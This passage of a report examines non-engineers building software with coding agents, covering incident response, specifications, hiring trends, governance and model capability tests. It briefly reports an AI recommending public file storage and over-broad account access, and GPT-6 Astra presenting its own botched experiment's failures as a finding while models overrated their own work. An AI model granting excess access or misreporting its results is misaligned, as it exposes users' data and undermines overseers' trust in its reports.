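Trent also argues that incident response slows down when fewer people know how a system behaves, but doesn't measure the delay. It also isn't obvious who should respond to an incident. At manager.dev's company, the whole team is responsible for non-engineers' changes. In its one such incident so far, a change affected something it shouldn't have, and the manager who had missed this in review noticed and fixed it. Intercom expects whoever releases a change to watch it go live and be ready to reverse it. A product manager can do that, but engineers still have to make the repair.

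Engineers can also refuse to be on call for software that isn't ready. USENIX describes a production readiness review, in which engineers check a service's monitoring, security, capacity and plans for recovery before they take responsibility for it. An operations team's homemade tool could go through a shorter version of this review once other people depend on it.

AI agents now do a good deal of the diagnosis. Diviner, the agent that Ghosh and colleagues built, has helped with several thousand incidents at Meta. It found the exact cause in 45% of the cases they scored and gave useful direction in 60%. Half the time, it produced a first useful theory within seven minutes. When engineers used it, the time from detecting a problem to controlling it was about 52% shorter, but their total effort before that point was only about 15% lower. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the incidents may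 have differed in other ways, but it suggests that AI shortens incidents more than it reduces engineers' work.

Engineers still decide what to do about the problem. A similar agent, *ARGUS* (2026), reports the likely cause, a confidence rating, the evidence and a numbered list of fixes for the engineer to judge. Linear and Anthropic are testing agents that fix bugs automatically, but people still have to review the code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Diviner learns from a large collection of past incidents that Meta's engineers have reviewed. A small company is unlikely to have such a collection, especially for a tool that an operations team built last month.

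### Writing down the reasons

Much of the trouble in reviewing and repairing code arises because nobody recorded why it was changed. When someone vibe codes, the reasons are scattered through a conversation that they rarely save. Repeating the same prompt won't recover them, because it can produce different code.

Díaz and colleagues propose spec-driven development, in which every significant change starts with a written specification. The team stores it with the code and treats it as the authority. If the program and the specification disagree, somebody must correct one of them openly. They distinguish two levels:

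- A system specification holds the rules that every change must follow, such as storing times in UTC. Senior engineers look after it, and agents read it in every session, usually as the repository's instruction file.
- A feature specification describes one change, with its purpose, its limits and tests of whether it works. The person responsible for the change writes it.

One example is a refund that a customer might request twice by pressing a button again. The specification requires the shop to pay exactly once, however often the same request arrives. An engineer can turn this into a test that sends the request twice and checks for a single payment.

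The specification also makes review easier. Suppose three agents write the refund feature. One has the database reject duplicate requests, another locks each request while it is being processed, and the third checks whether a refund exists and creates one if not. All three versions work when a product manager tries them. But if two requests reach the third version at the same moment, both checks can find no refund, and the shop can pay twice. A reviewer who knows that the shop must pay exactly once can reject this version immediately, but a reviewer who has only the instruction "add refunds" has nothing to judge it by.

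The agent must also stop and ask when the specification leaves something open, and the team records the answer. In the shop's 2 a.m. incident, the engineer would know from a line such as "show the refund date but never change it" that the overwriting was a mistake, even if the product manager was asleep.

Product managers are well placed to write feature specifications because they know what customers need, and they don't have to read code to do it. Deng and colleagues' experiment suggests that, for security, they should leave the technical design to the agent or an engineer.

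The evidence that specifications help is still thin. Díaz and colleagues relied heavily on practitioners' accounts, used invented examples, and say that nobody has measured the effects. A specification helps only if someone reads it. Brodzinski's account of engineers passing AI-written specifications straight to their agents shows how a team could follow every step of this method and still lose the reasoning.

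### Are employers looking for more developers?

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, US job postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and mid-2026. All postings fell by 7% over the same period. If AI were making developers unnecessary, we would expect developer postings to do worse than the rest. But they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which implies that they were about 37% below it when the rise began and have recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

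This doesn't show that coding agents caused the increase. Very few companies can have changed their hiring plans the week Claude Code came out, so its release is only a convenient starting date. A market that has fallen by more than a third may also recover for ordinary reasons, such as companies filling jobs they had left empty.

Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026, then generally recovered the most in the last year. Agents might have increased demand for these workers, although developers' share of postings has been falling in Germany, where companies can use the same agents. Or the occupations that fell furthest may just have had the most to regain. AI can't explain all of the fall, because it began before ChatGPT existed.

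A better test would compare similar companies that adopted agents at different times, much as He and colleagues compared developers. It would also need to count hires, since a job posting may not lead to one. Even then, it might not show whether vibe coding by non-engineers creates work for developers, because jobs with AI in the title account for 37% of the increase in developer postings, and many of these may be for building AI products.

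### What happens to beginners

Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. The other 29% combines all other levels, so postings for beginners may have fallen while those for people with a few years' experience rose. Hiring Lab thinks AI may be shifting demand towards senior staff, but calls its evidence preliminary.

Beginners can use the tools. A study by He and colleagues found that AI increased the number of pull requests by 27% among the most junior developers and by 42% among senior ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the work that remains, such as reviewing other people's changes and repairing systems at night, depends on experience that beginners don't have yet. They used to gain some of it from small, well-defined tasks, like correcting text or adding a date to a page, which a product manager can now do with an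 agent.

They may also be learning less from their colleagues. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers agreed that reviews now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One developer said they had become a go-between for the author's AI. An author who only pastes the reviewer's comments into an agent learns nothing from them, even if the next version is better.

Companies could have beginner engineers review non-engineers' pull requests alongside a senior engineer. The beginners would see many small changes and a wide range of mistakes, and could ask the product manager what each change was for. The 14.5 hours a week in the earlier example would then provide some training as well, although the senior engineer would need more than 14.5 hours at first.

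## What stops a whole team or company from adopting it?

Most companies have bought AI tools without changing the rules and jobs around them. A product manager may have a coding agent but no access to the company's code, no permission to release anything and no reward for trying. Companies that want non-engineers to build software have to decide who may see which data, who approves changes and who maintains them.

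### Why the same tool spreads in one company and not another

Almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, compared with 17.3% of people with organisational accounts elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues point out that if adoption depended only on the model's quality, use would be similar wherever people have the same model. They think the difference comes from working conditions, such as access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results.

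Even among people who have adopted Codex, those at OpenAI use it differently from those in other organisations. In one week of June 2026, 67.4% of Codex users in other organisations never had more than one agent working at a time, compared with 10.7% at OpenAI. At OpenAI, 96.2% of users used a "skill", a saved set of instructions for a task that colleagues can share, compared with 30.4% in other organisations.

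OpenAI ran training sessions and collected regular feedback while its staff were switching to Codex. It also employs people who know AI well and work close to the product. Other companies can't easily copy that, so some of the gap would remain even if they all removed their obstacles. But OpenAI's pattern of use in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of other organisations in mid-2026, so a company can change a great deal in under a year.

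### What has to change besides the tool

Johnston and colleagues compare coding agents to electric motors. Many factories first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The bigger gains came when they gave machines smaller motors and rearranged the factory floor around the work, which took decades. Companies may adapt to agents faster, because trying a new way of working on a computer costs much less than rebuilding a factory.

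Economists call the extra changes complementary investments. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how these investments make a new technology look disappointing at first. Syverson (2026) explains that when a company pays people to redesign its processes, its accounts record the cost but don't count the new process as something it has made, so measured productivity falls. Later, the company benefits from the process without counting it as an input, so productivity growth looks better than it is. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

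Suppose a product team completes 20 changes a month. For three months, it spends a fifth of its time preparing test data, writing instructions for agents and training people, so it completes only 16 a month. If it then completes 26 a month, it makes up the 12 lost changes in two months. But a manager who judged the project in the third month would see only a 20% drop in output and would probably cancel it.

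The J-curve can also become an excuse for disappointing results, which could mean either that a company is investing for later or that it is wasting its money. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI might or might not have such a curve (Fortune, 2026). US output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, but Syverson notes that the acceleration began while AI investment was still small.

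One way to judge how far a company has adopted AI is to look at what it has changed besides its software subscriptions. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow at most firms, consisting mostly of subscriptions. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the J-curve, where productivity dips before it recovers, because companies have the tools but lag in specification, verification and governance. That seems too optimistic for a company that has only bought subscriptions, since it hasn't yet made the investments that would lead to a recovery.

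Companies can also damage working routines when they adopt AI. MIT Sloan reports research by Kristina McElheran and others in which older firms used structured management practices less after adopting AI, and this decline accounted for nearly a third of their productivity losses. The research covered industrial AI rather than coding agents, but a product team could make a similar mistake if it dropped planning and reviews because building had become quick.

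### What surveys of product organisations found

The most detailed evidence on product organisations comes from the survey of 309 product leaders that Elezea cited. Two training and networking groups, Product Circle and Product Institute, ran it in April and May 2026. Far more respondents had adopted coding assistants than thought AI strengthened their operating model, meaning how their organisation makes decisions and gets work done. According to Product Institute's *The new bottleneck isn't building. It's deciding* (2026), almost a third said AI was exposing existing weaknesses or making things worse.

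About half saw a high impact from AI in engineering, and 45% in design and prototyping. The figures for strategic planning, testing, customer support and work between teams were all below 10%. AI has evidently helped more with work that one person can do with a tool than with work that requires several people to agree.

AI was strengthening the operating model at 48.1% of organisations with up to 50 people, but at only 19.6% of those with 500 or more. The large ones were more than twice as likely to run formal AI training, so a lack of training can't explain the difference. Melissa Perri, who founded Product Institute, thinks large organisations measure how many people use the tools while small ones redesign the work. Large organisations also have more departments to consult and more customers to lose, which makes redesign harder.

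Organisations with mature operating models were about 1.7 times as likely to say that AI was strengthening them. Good organisation may help, but people who think well of their employer might also rate it highly on both questions.

Other surveys found similar gaps between individual use and organisational change. The table also includes Productside's *The State of AI for Product Management Report 2026* (2026), UXCam's *The State of AI in Product Management 2026* (2026) and the Productboard survey discussed in Product Team Success' *100% of PMs Use AI. A Third Have No Strategy* (2026).

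| Survey | People surveyed | Use of AI | What the organisation had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Institute | 309 | 87.7% had adopted coding assistants | 36.1% said AI strengthened the operating model |
| Productside | Over 250 | Four in five used AI daily | One in four had a strategy |
| UXCam | 157 | 99% used AI | 70% of leaders had raised AI budgets, but 6% had set formal AI goals |
| Productboard | 379 | All used AI | More than a third had no governance |

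All these organisations sell training or software to product teams, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so the high rates of use may be inflated. This bias is less likely to explain the lack of goals and rules, because enthusiasts should be more likely than others to work at companies that have them.

### Access to code and data

Product professionals in UXCam's survey named access as the biggest obstacle, with 30% choosing it, ahead of model quality. A product manager who can't open the company's code can build a separate prototype but can't change the real product. An operations employee who can't reach the order database has to copy data out by hand, which is slower and often less safe.

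Companies that solved access problems for other reasons may find adoption easier. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms that did more remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 later mentioned generative AI more in their job postings. Remote work had required investments in data systems, cloud access and security, which these firms could reuse. This is only a correlation, and companies that like new technology may have adopted both.

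At epilot, which makes software for energy companies, Viljami Kuosmanen opened all 219 of the company's code repositories to non-engineers. In *Our Entire Company Ships Code Now*, Kuosmanen describes how they use the company's chat system to tell an agent in everyday language what they want changed, and the agent works out which repository to edit. Every pull request produces a link to a working preview, so people can try the change without installing anything. The agents work in an isolated environment with no access to customer data or production databases.

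Access to coding agents isn't enough to get most non-engineers to build software. More than 50 non-engineers at epilot had agents, but only 11 had pull requests accepted over 60 days, contributing 40 of the 629 that the company accepted. One of them, a product manager, built automatic labels for uploaded files, a feature he had specified three months earlier. Kuosmanen also reports that Intercom gave Claude Code to over 1,000 non-engineers, of whom more than 300 became weekly users.

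It can be harder to give employees access to data than to code because data includes information about customers. Ryan, the chief technology officer of the clothing rental company airCloset, describes a tool that searches 991 internal tables in ordinary language, so employees can find the right data without learning the database's structure. Ryan also describes a separate tool that lets non-engineers publish apps in a protected area, so the company can control where the apps run.

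### Security rules, and who may approve a change

Companies often have good reasons to restrict AI tools. A designer whom Li and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 said the legal team required a signed agreement before people could use certain tools. The agreement had to state where the data would go, how long the supplier would keep it and that nobody would train AI on it. A product manager in the same study had seen many people paste keys and passwords for live databases into their prompts.

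Many companies also don't let the author of a change approve it. Auditors call this separation of duties, and it makes mistakes and fraud less likely. It depends on the second person understanding what they are approving. In a finance team where nobody reads code, a colleague can confirm that a refund form works but can't tell whether it exposes bank details. So the team needs an engineer to review the change, and engineers may already have little time for reviews.

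If a coding agent counts as the author of a change, the employee who asked for the change could claim to be an independent reviewer. Under epilot's rules, whoever starts the agent is responsible for its output, so someone else must approve it.

A few weeks after epilot opened its code to non-engineers, one of them bypassed the automated checks and released a change to customers without review. The change did no damage, but epilot then removed the permissions that had allowed this. Non-engineers and agents can now only propose changes, which engineers review and merge. Kuosmanen says the rules that followed increased trust and use, though epilot didn't measure their effect separately.

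The consultancy Thoughtworks had a similar scare with a video-assembly tool that its marketing department had vibe coded as a prototype. The department asked the firm's AI engineers to make it suitable for the firm's 10,000 employees. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI recommended making the tool's file storage public, on the grounds that every company does it. It also gave an automated account far more access than the task needed. The engineers caught both problems before they caused harm.

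Thoughtworks now loads a file of security rules into every session and adds automated checks, because an agent can ignore written instructions. The company then gave a safer version of the tool to 150 people at an internal hackathon. Koul and colleagues argue that even internal prototypes must meet the company's security standards, partly because its client contracts require it.

### Who looks after it when the builder leaves

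A vibe-coded tool often depends on one person's memory. Díaz and colleagues note that when a developer leaves, the context built up in conversations with the AI is lost too. The same would happen if a finance analyst left, and their successor might not know that the monthly report comes from a program the analyst made.

Suppose a company has 60 such tools, each with a different builder, and 15% of its staff leave every year. Nine tools lose their builder in the first year, and about 23 within three years. Transfers within the company add to the total. A builder who has changed departments can still help, but their new manager may object if this takes several hours a month.

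Ownership can also become unclear even if no one leaves. A product manager in Li and colleagues' study said, in effect, that AI drafts had become something "we all just poke at", with no one person's design behind them. If five people have changed a tool, each may assume that another is checking it.

Epilot's rule makes somebody responsible for each change but doesn't cover who takes over when that person leaves. Monaco's *Scaling Engineering Contributions* describes a way to make the handover easier. Engineers at the software company set standard patterns for code, and automated checks reject changes that don't follow them. A designer's code then has much the same structure as an engineer's, so someone who didn't write it can follow it. A company could also keep a list of its small internal tools, with an owner, a stand-in and a shutdown date for each, and switch each tool off on that date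 unless someone still needs it.

### Jobs and routines that don't reward building

Building software takes time from work that the employer measures. An operations employee may spend a week making a tool that saves the department time, but miss a personal target for processed orders. A designer at a large company told Li and colleagues that vibe coding could blur responsibilities and conflict with performance expectations, especially where policies are strict and team structures are rigid.

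Employers often don't make clear what they want from employees. In Product Institute's survey, 61.9% of product managers named the lack of a clear AI strategy as a top challenge, compared with 19.0% of top executives. The executives may have a strategy but not have explained it in usable terms. A product manager told to "use more AI" still doesn't know whether to spend Friday building a prototype or calling customers. LinkedIn gives clearer guidance in its career ladder for builders.

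Approval routines can also cancel out the time saved. If a committee meets once a month, a prototype built in one day may wait four weeks for a decision. In IDC's *The process implications of Vibe programming* (2026), Niel Nickolaisen, an adviser at the research firm, suggests treating a project as an experiment and measuring the first version's effect before deciding whether to continue. He would also let teams make most decisions themselves and consult senior people only about decisions that affect the outcome.

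Faster approval is sensible for software that a company can easily withdraw, but it would be risky for a payroll system, where even a short experiment could leave people unpaid. A company that wants faster approval has to agree beforehand which mistakes it can tolerate.

### Pride and embarrassment

Some people avoid AI because they worry about what their colleagues will think. A junior software engineer told Li and colleagues that they felt "a bit ashamed" to use it in front of sceptical senior engineers, who considered its code wordy and amateurish. A product manager with no engineering training might feel even more exposed.

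Engineers may also resent changes from people who haven't learned their trade, partly out of professional pride and partly because they have to deal with the faults. One critic saw no benefit in non-engineers sending code directly to developers. The manager at manager.dev replies that designers can make small changes to text and buttons themselves, which frees engineers from a stream of minor requests. This argument holds only if the designers can tell which changes are small.

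Monaco uses automated checks to avoid arguments about style. When reviewers keep making the same comment, its engineers try to turn it into a rule that software can enforce. A product manager then gets the correction from a program while working, instead of from a senior engineer in front of the team. At epilot, people use agents in shared channels, where engineers can watch and step in. This probably makes AI use seem normal, though a nervous beginner might prefer to practise in private.

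Attitudes may matter less than these stories suggest. In UXCam's survey, adoption was 58% among sceptics and 66% among believers. A company may therefore achieve more by fixing access than by trying to persuade everyone.

### Uneven skill and too little time to learn

A few people often get most of the benefit. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* reports that about 80% of the software engineers it surveyed saw an average gain in speed of around 3%, while the top 20% averaged 55%. The overall average is

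0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 55% = 13.4%

which is far from the typical experience of either group. These are engineers' own estimates, and non-engineers may differ more, since some have a strong technical background and others have none.

An engineering executive quoted by Jellyfish (2026) describes a small group of experts and others who "do not take the time to learn". Those others may not have the time. If a manager adds a course to someone's normal workload, that person has to fall behind on other work or study in the evening.

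Epilot needed little formal training. Kuosmanen ran three one-hour sessions, for designers, support staff and people in sales and marketing. Product managers didn't need one because their engineering teams had already invited them to take part. Within three weeks, every team had someone contributing. But epilot had prepared previews, documentation and standard components for the agents to use, so an hour's training would probably achieve less at a company without them.

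Sharing skills, like those in Codex, is another way to spread expertise. If one operations employee works out how to make an agent check supplier invoices, colleagues can reuse the instructions, though they still need to know what a wrong invoice looks like.

### Cost, and the tools nobody approved

Subscriptions are cheap compared with salaries, but the cost per active user can be much higher than the advertised price. Resident's *Secure vibe coding* (2026) lists a team plan for the coding tool Cursor at $40 per person a month in September 2026. For 200 non-engineers, that is $96,000 a year. If only 30% of them (60 people) use it regularly, as at Intercom, each active user costs about $133 a month. If their time costs $40 an hour, the tool has to save each of them about three hours and 20 minutes a month to cover the subscriptions, before any charges for heavy use.

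A company could spend less on subscriptions by starting with volunteers and reassigning unused ones. OpenAI instead removed limits for its staff, which encourages experiments but is much easier for a company that owns the model. Many employers seem willing to pay, since 70% of leaders in UXCam's survey had increased their AI budgets.

Security features can cost extra. Resident reports that Lovable includes single sign-on in its $50-a-month business plan but reserves audit logs and scheduled security scans for its enterprise plan. An employee who buys the cheapest plan may therefore build good apps that the security team can't see.

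People also use tools without permission when the approved route is slow or doesn't exist. *Vibe Coding in Practice* found accounts of analysts and policy staff who built automations and public forms without involving their IT departments. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* warns that this "shadow AI" continues and says companies need acceptable-use policies. A company can't review or maintain tools it doesn't know about. Some of the exposed apps that Red Access found probably began this way.

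A ban may make the problem harder to see, because employees who have already saved hours with a tool have a reason to keep using it quietly. A company is more likely to find risky projects if it offers an approved tool that is nearly as convenient and lets people register existing projects without punishment.

### Matching approval to risk

A company can require more approval for vibe coding as the possible harm increases, rather than banning it or allowing it without limits. *Is vibe coding ready for prime time*, from ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage IT, proposes levels of risk and puts prototypes, internal tools and scripts outside production in the "green light" group. It also recommends naming someone to review and approve the code. But a lunch rota and a refund form are both internal tools, so a policy should consider what data a tool handles as well as who uses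 it.

At Fortuna Health, which works with the US public health insurance programme Medicaid, the chief executive built a bot that collects news from 142 sources, and the chief operating officer built a tool that extracts obligations from contracts, both without an engineering team. But any project that touches health information or members' records has to go through code review and security scanning, according to Macreery (2026), in *The missing network policy in vibe coding security*. This rule is easy to remember, though it may miss other sensitive material, such as secrets in contracts.

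Epilot labels data red, yellow or green to show what employees may give an AI tool. They may never share red data, which includes customers' personal data, passwords and security documents. They must remove identifying details from yellow data, such as interview transcripts and survey answers, before sharing it with the tool. Green data, such as public documents and their own drafts, is safe to use.

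A policy that combines these ideas with the usual stages of software might look like this:

| Kind of software | Data it may use | Who approves it | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Invented or public | The builder | An approved tool that keeps apps private by default |
| Internal tool | Company data with nothing personal or secret | The team's manager, after an automated security scan | A company login, an owner and a stand-in |
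| Production software, or any tool with sensitive data | Only what the task requires | An engineer who didn't build it | Code review, tests, a way to undo changes and someone to respond to failures |

Under this policy, a product manager could build the customer feedback dashboard with invented comments without asking anyone. If it used real comments and customers' names, an engineer would have to approve it, even if only the product manager used it. If someone first removed the names and other identifying details, the manager could approve it as an ordinary internal tool. This quicker approval gives the builder a reason to use less sensitive data.

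The policy also has to apply again when the software changes. Fowler describes how "it's just a prototype" often turns into a plan to release it the following week, with no time for a risk assessment. New data, users outside the team or a process that depends on the tool should each trigger another check. People in a hurry may forget the check, so it helps to build it into the system. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI vibe coding platform*, a design from a company that sells such infrastructure, lets employees create apps in one area and move them to production only through an approval process with security checks.

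Companies have little evidence on where to set these limits. Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed 266 sources and found no study that evaluated a rule for moving prototypes into production or a policy based on levels of risk. A company could start by recording how long each approval takes, how many serious faults it catches and how many unregistered tools turn up later. If approvals take weeks and rarely catch anything in small internal tools, the company can loosen the rules for the middle level without changing those for customer data.

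## Will the skill still matter as AI improves?

A company may need a year to train its product managers, prepare safe test data and agree on who approves what, and coding agents will have changed several times by then. Models have already taken over much of the work of operating an agent. A product manager's ability to judge what the company needs, spot plausible but wrong results and choose what is worth making should stay valuable for longer, because models are weaker at these tasks.

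Vibe coding might become universal, as using a spreadsheet did. People who understand a problem often find it easier to solve it themselves than to explain it to someone else, and once most of them can build their own software, employers start to expect it. It might instead stay with a minority, as building with low-code tools did, because most people have other work to do and don't want to maintain software. Or it might stop being a distinct skill. If an agent asks sensible questions and checks its own work, getting software from it takes no more training than asking a competent colleague. Non-engineers might then make more software than ever, but employers would have little reason to test whether they can use an agent.

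### Spreadsheets became ordinary without becoming reliable

Before personal computers, a manager who wanted to know how a price rise would affect next year's profit could recalculate every affected figure on paper or ask the company's computer department for a program. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, came out in 1979 and recalculated the figures automatically, so people who knew the business could build the calculation themselves. They sent the files to colleagues, who had to open and change them, and this probably did more than any formal requirement to make spreadsheets an ordinary part of office work.

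Office workers built a lot this way. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites a study of files from the energy company Enron, in which 9,120 spreadsheets contained more than 20 million formulas, or about 2,200 each.

They also made many mistakes. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and an average of 3.9% of cells contained an error. This is close to the rate for professional programmers, who made errors in 1.9–3.7% of lines in four large collections of inspected code. But a final figure that depends on a chain of cells is wrong if any of them is wrong. If errors fall independently, the chance of at least one in *n* cells is

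1 − (1 − 0.039)ⁿ

which is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100.

Inspections of spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of 85 files. Most of the inspectors were commercial auditors, whose clients may have sent them unusually important or complicated files, so 94% isn't a reliable rate for all spreadsheets. A press release about a literature review by Pak-Lok Poon and colleagues, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), still repeats the figure and calls the errors critical, although an error isn't necessarily critical.

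These averages don't give a separate rate for untrained users. Panko reports that people with less than six months' experience make at most about twice as many errors as others, and that further experience helps little. Even if experience halved the 3.9% error rate, a chain of 100 cells would still have an 86% chance of containing an error. Across nine experiments, people inspecting spreadsheets found about 60% of the errors, and in one study experience made inspectors faster but no more accurate. Panko thinks spreadsheet builders are overconfident because they remember the errors they fix and never learn about those they miss.

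So employers can come to expect a skill that most people practise quite badly, as long as the mistakes are hard to see. This makes vibe coding more likely to spread, but it doesn't mean the results will be good. A wrong total in a spreadsheet usually harms only those who rely on it, but a vibe-coded app can leave a database open for a stranger to find and copy. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to restrict who publishes apps than they ever had to restrict spreadsheets. Another difference is that agents can run hundreds of tests on a program, which few spreadsheet users did by hand.

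### Managers took over the typing

When managers began to type for themselves, they took work away from typists and spent their own time on it. Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* describes how the writer's mother, a secretary, took dictation, typed each letter and put it in a book for her boss to sign. She went on maternity leave in 1982, and when she returned the bosses had started typing for themselves, "seemingly overnight".

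That is one person's memory of one office, but the occupation as a whole shrank much more slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected it to lose 93,000 jobs between 2002 and 2012. According to Arizona State University's *Word Processors and Typists*, about 46,000 people in the United States still did this work in 2025, and that number should fall another 28% by 2035.

Most managers never became as fast or accurate as trained typists. But word processors let them correct a mistake without retyping the page, so slow, clumsy typing became good enough. Coding agents may similarly let product managers produce acceptable software without becoming engineers.

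The work that managers absorbed still took up their time. In *Why Microsoft Office is a bigger productivity drain than Candy Crush Saga*, Harford (2018) complains that PowerPoint has made everyone an amateur slide designer, and that well-paid managers take far too long to produce ugly slides. Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* discusses 20 case studies that the economist Peter Sassone began in 1985 at five large US corporations. Sassone's 1992 paper linked low office productivity to "staffing imbalances".

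Suppose a manager earns $60 an hour and a typist $20. If the manager spends ten minutes dictating and checking a letter and the typist spends 15 minutes typing it, the letter costs $15. If the manager types it alone in 20 minutes, it costs $20. Without the typist, the company pays more for each letter, but it may notice only the salary it saved, because nobody records the manager's extra ten minutes. Similarly, if product managers take over engineers' work, a company could notice that it employs fewer engineers but overlook that its product managers visit fewer customers.

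### Low-code tools spread faster than the people expected to use them

Forecasts for low-code tools were much like those for vibe coding. Techzine's *Citizen developers to outnumber professionals coders by 4 to 1* reports that the research firm Gartner predicted four "citizen developers" for every professional developer by 2023. The term covered anyone outside the IT department who wrote even a script. Gartner (2022) then predicted that people outside formal IT departments would make up at least 80% of low-code users by 2026, up from 60% in 2021.

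Actual uptake looks much lower, although each count measures something different:

- In a survey covered by ADTmag's *Study Indicates Enterprise Shift to 'Citizen Developers' Is Nearing Tipping Point* (2017), nearly 60% of companies' custom apps came from outside the IT department, but people without programming training had made only 30% of those. That is about 18% of all custom apps.
- ServiceNow, which sells low-code tools, reported that only 6% of low-code development happened without any help from IT.
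- In Kissflow's *CIO Low-Code Strategy Pulse Report 2025* (2025), another vendor's survey, 86% of technology leaders had adopted a low-code platform. But 42% of IT leaders said business users were only 1–5% of the people building apps.

These figures don't disprove Gartner's forecast, because a trained programmer employed by a marketing department counts as being outside IT, and someone can use a low-code tool without building a whole app. A forecast about "users outside IT" can therefore come true even if few untrained people build anything by themselves.

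Plans have also run ahead of practice. In 2017, 82% of businesses expected citizen developers to become more important within two years. In Forrester's Developer Survey, 2025, 89% of development executives said their firm had a citizen developer strategy or was planning one. Some of those firms may have been planning one for years.

ServiceNow blames the low uptake partly on a lack of skill, since some people find even low-code tools too difficult. Coding agents lower that barrier a good deal, but they don't give an operations employee more free time or access to the order database. So vibe coding will probably reach more people than low-code did, but some people who could do it still won't.

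Engineers might also become so productive that few others need to build software. Forrester's *The Low-Code Market Could Approach $50 Billion By 2028* considers a scenario in which AI makes ordinary programming so quick that professionals abandon low-code tools, and growth in the low-code market slows to about 11% a year. Forrester thought this unlikely. Similarly, if an engineer could deliver a small tool on the day a product manager asked for it, the product manager would have much less reason to vibe code it.

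### Operating the tool

Someone who vibe codes has to operate the tool, state precisely what they want, check the result and know what is worth building. Models are taking over the first of these tasks fastest. For example, agents now handle the error messages that Karpathy had to paste back by hand.

AI can improve quickly. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on 26 hard coding tasks. The share solved on the first attempt rose from 53% to 71%, and failures partway through a run in the terminal, where programs run from typed commands, almost disappeared. With so few tasks, the increase amounts to only about five more solved. Still, this single update would have made a course on rescuing stuck sessions lose some of its value.

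Models may also be replacing some of the engineering knowledge that once helped people use them. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". But in *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026), Specific Labs tested agents on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as calculating taxes and getting bills right. The best agent, which used Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The tasks depend on each company's own rules and conventions, so general programming skill isn't enough.

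### What Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to find out how much of its staff's work AI can do. In February 2026, senior researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks, mostly from his own job, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to complete each one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that the agents failed at all three.

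*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test that October, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, none of which reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

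A model that meets 82% of the requirements doesn't save 82% of the work, because somebody still has to find and fix the rest. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the model meets each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that the work needs no correction is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 98% | 82% |

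Real requirements aren't independent or equally difficult, but the table shows why a model can improve for a long time while people still have to check its work, and then take over a task quite suddenly. This has already happened with basic chart-making at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

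The same pattern may be starting in freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how AI agents performed on projects such as web apps, data analysis and graphic design. Human evaluators judged whether a paying client would accept the results. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the test first came out and 15.8% by July 2026, though clients would still have rejected most of the work.

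### What people still have to contribute

Models have taken over only some of the work of specifying what people want. They can fill in whatever most companies would want, such as a confirmation message after a refund. But a rule particular to one shop, such as never refunding delivery charges to wholesalers, has to be in the instructions or in a file the model can find. Examples don't always make up for missing instructions. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

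Agents may be more useful for reminding people of what they have left out. In one experiment Panko describes, 31% of spreadsheet errors were omissions. In another, participants estimating the cost of a wall often forgot to include the number of workers or days, although the instructions stated both. An agent can ask about a missing number more reliably than a busy person can remember it. Writing a complete request may therefore soon take less skill, but someone at the company will still have to know the answers to its questions.

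AI reviewers also increasingly share the work of checking. They already catch many bugs, but models are worse at detecting when a result is misleading. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In the November test, models also rated their own output above better work by people. Asking an agent whether its own work is good is therefore a weak check, especially for someone who has no other way to judge it.

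The spreadsheet experiments showed that people aren't very good at finding errors either, but someone who knows the business can notice a wrong figure that the agent has no reason to check.

Models have made the least progress in deciding what is worth building. In October, Epoch found that they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In November, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A model with good customer data might do better at choosing a product feature than at planning research. But a product manager also has to settle what the company will give up for that feature, which usually means persuading people.

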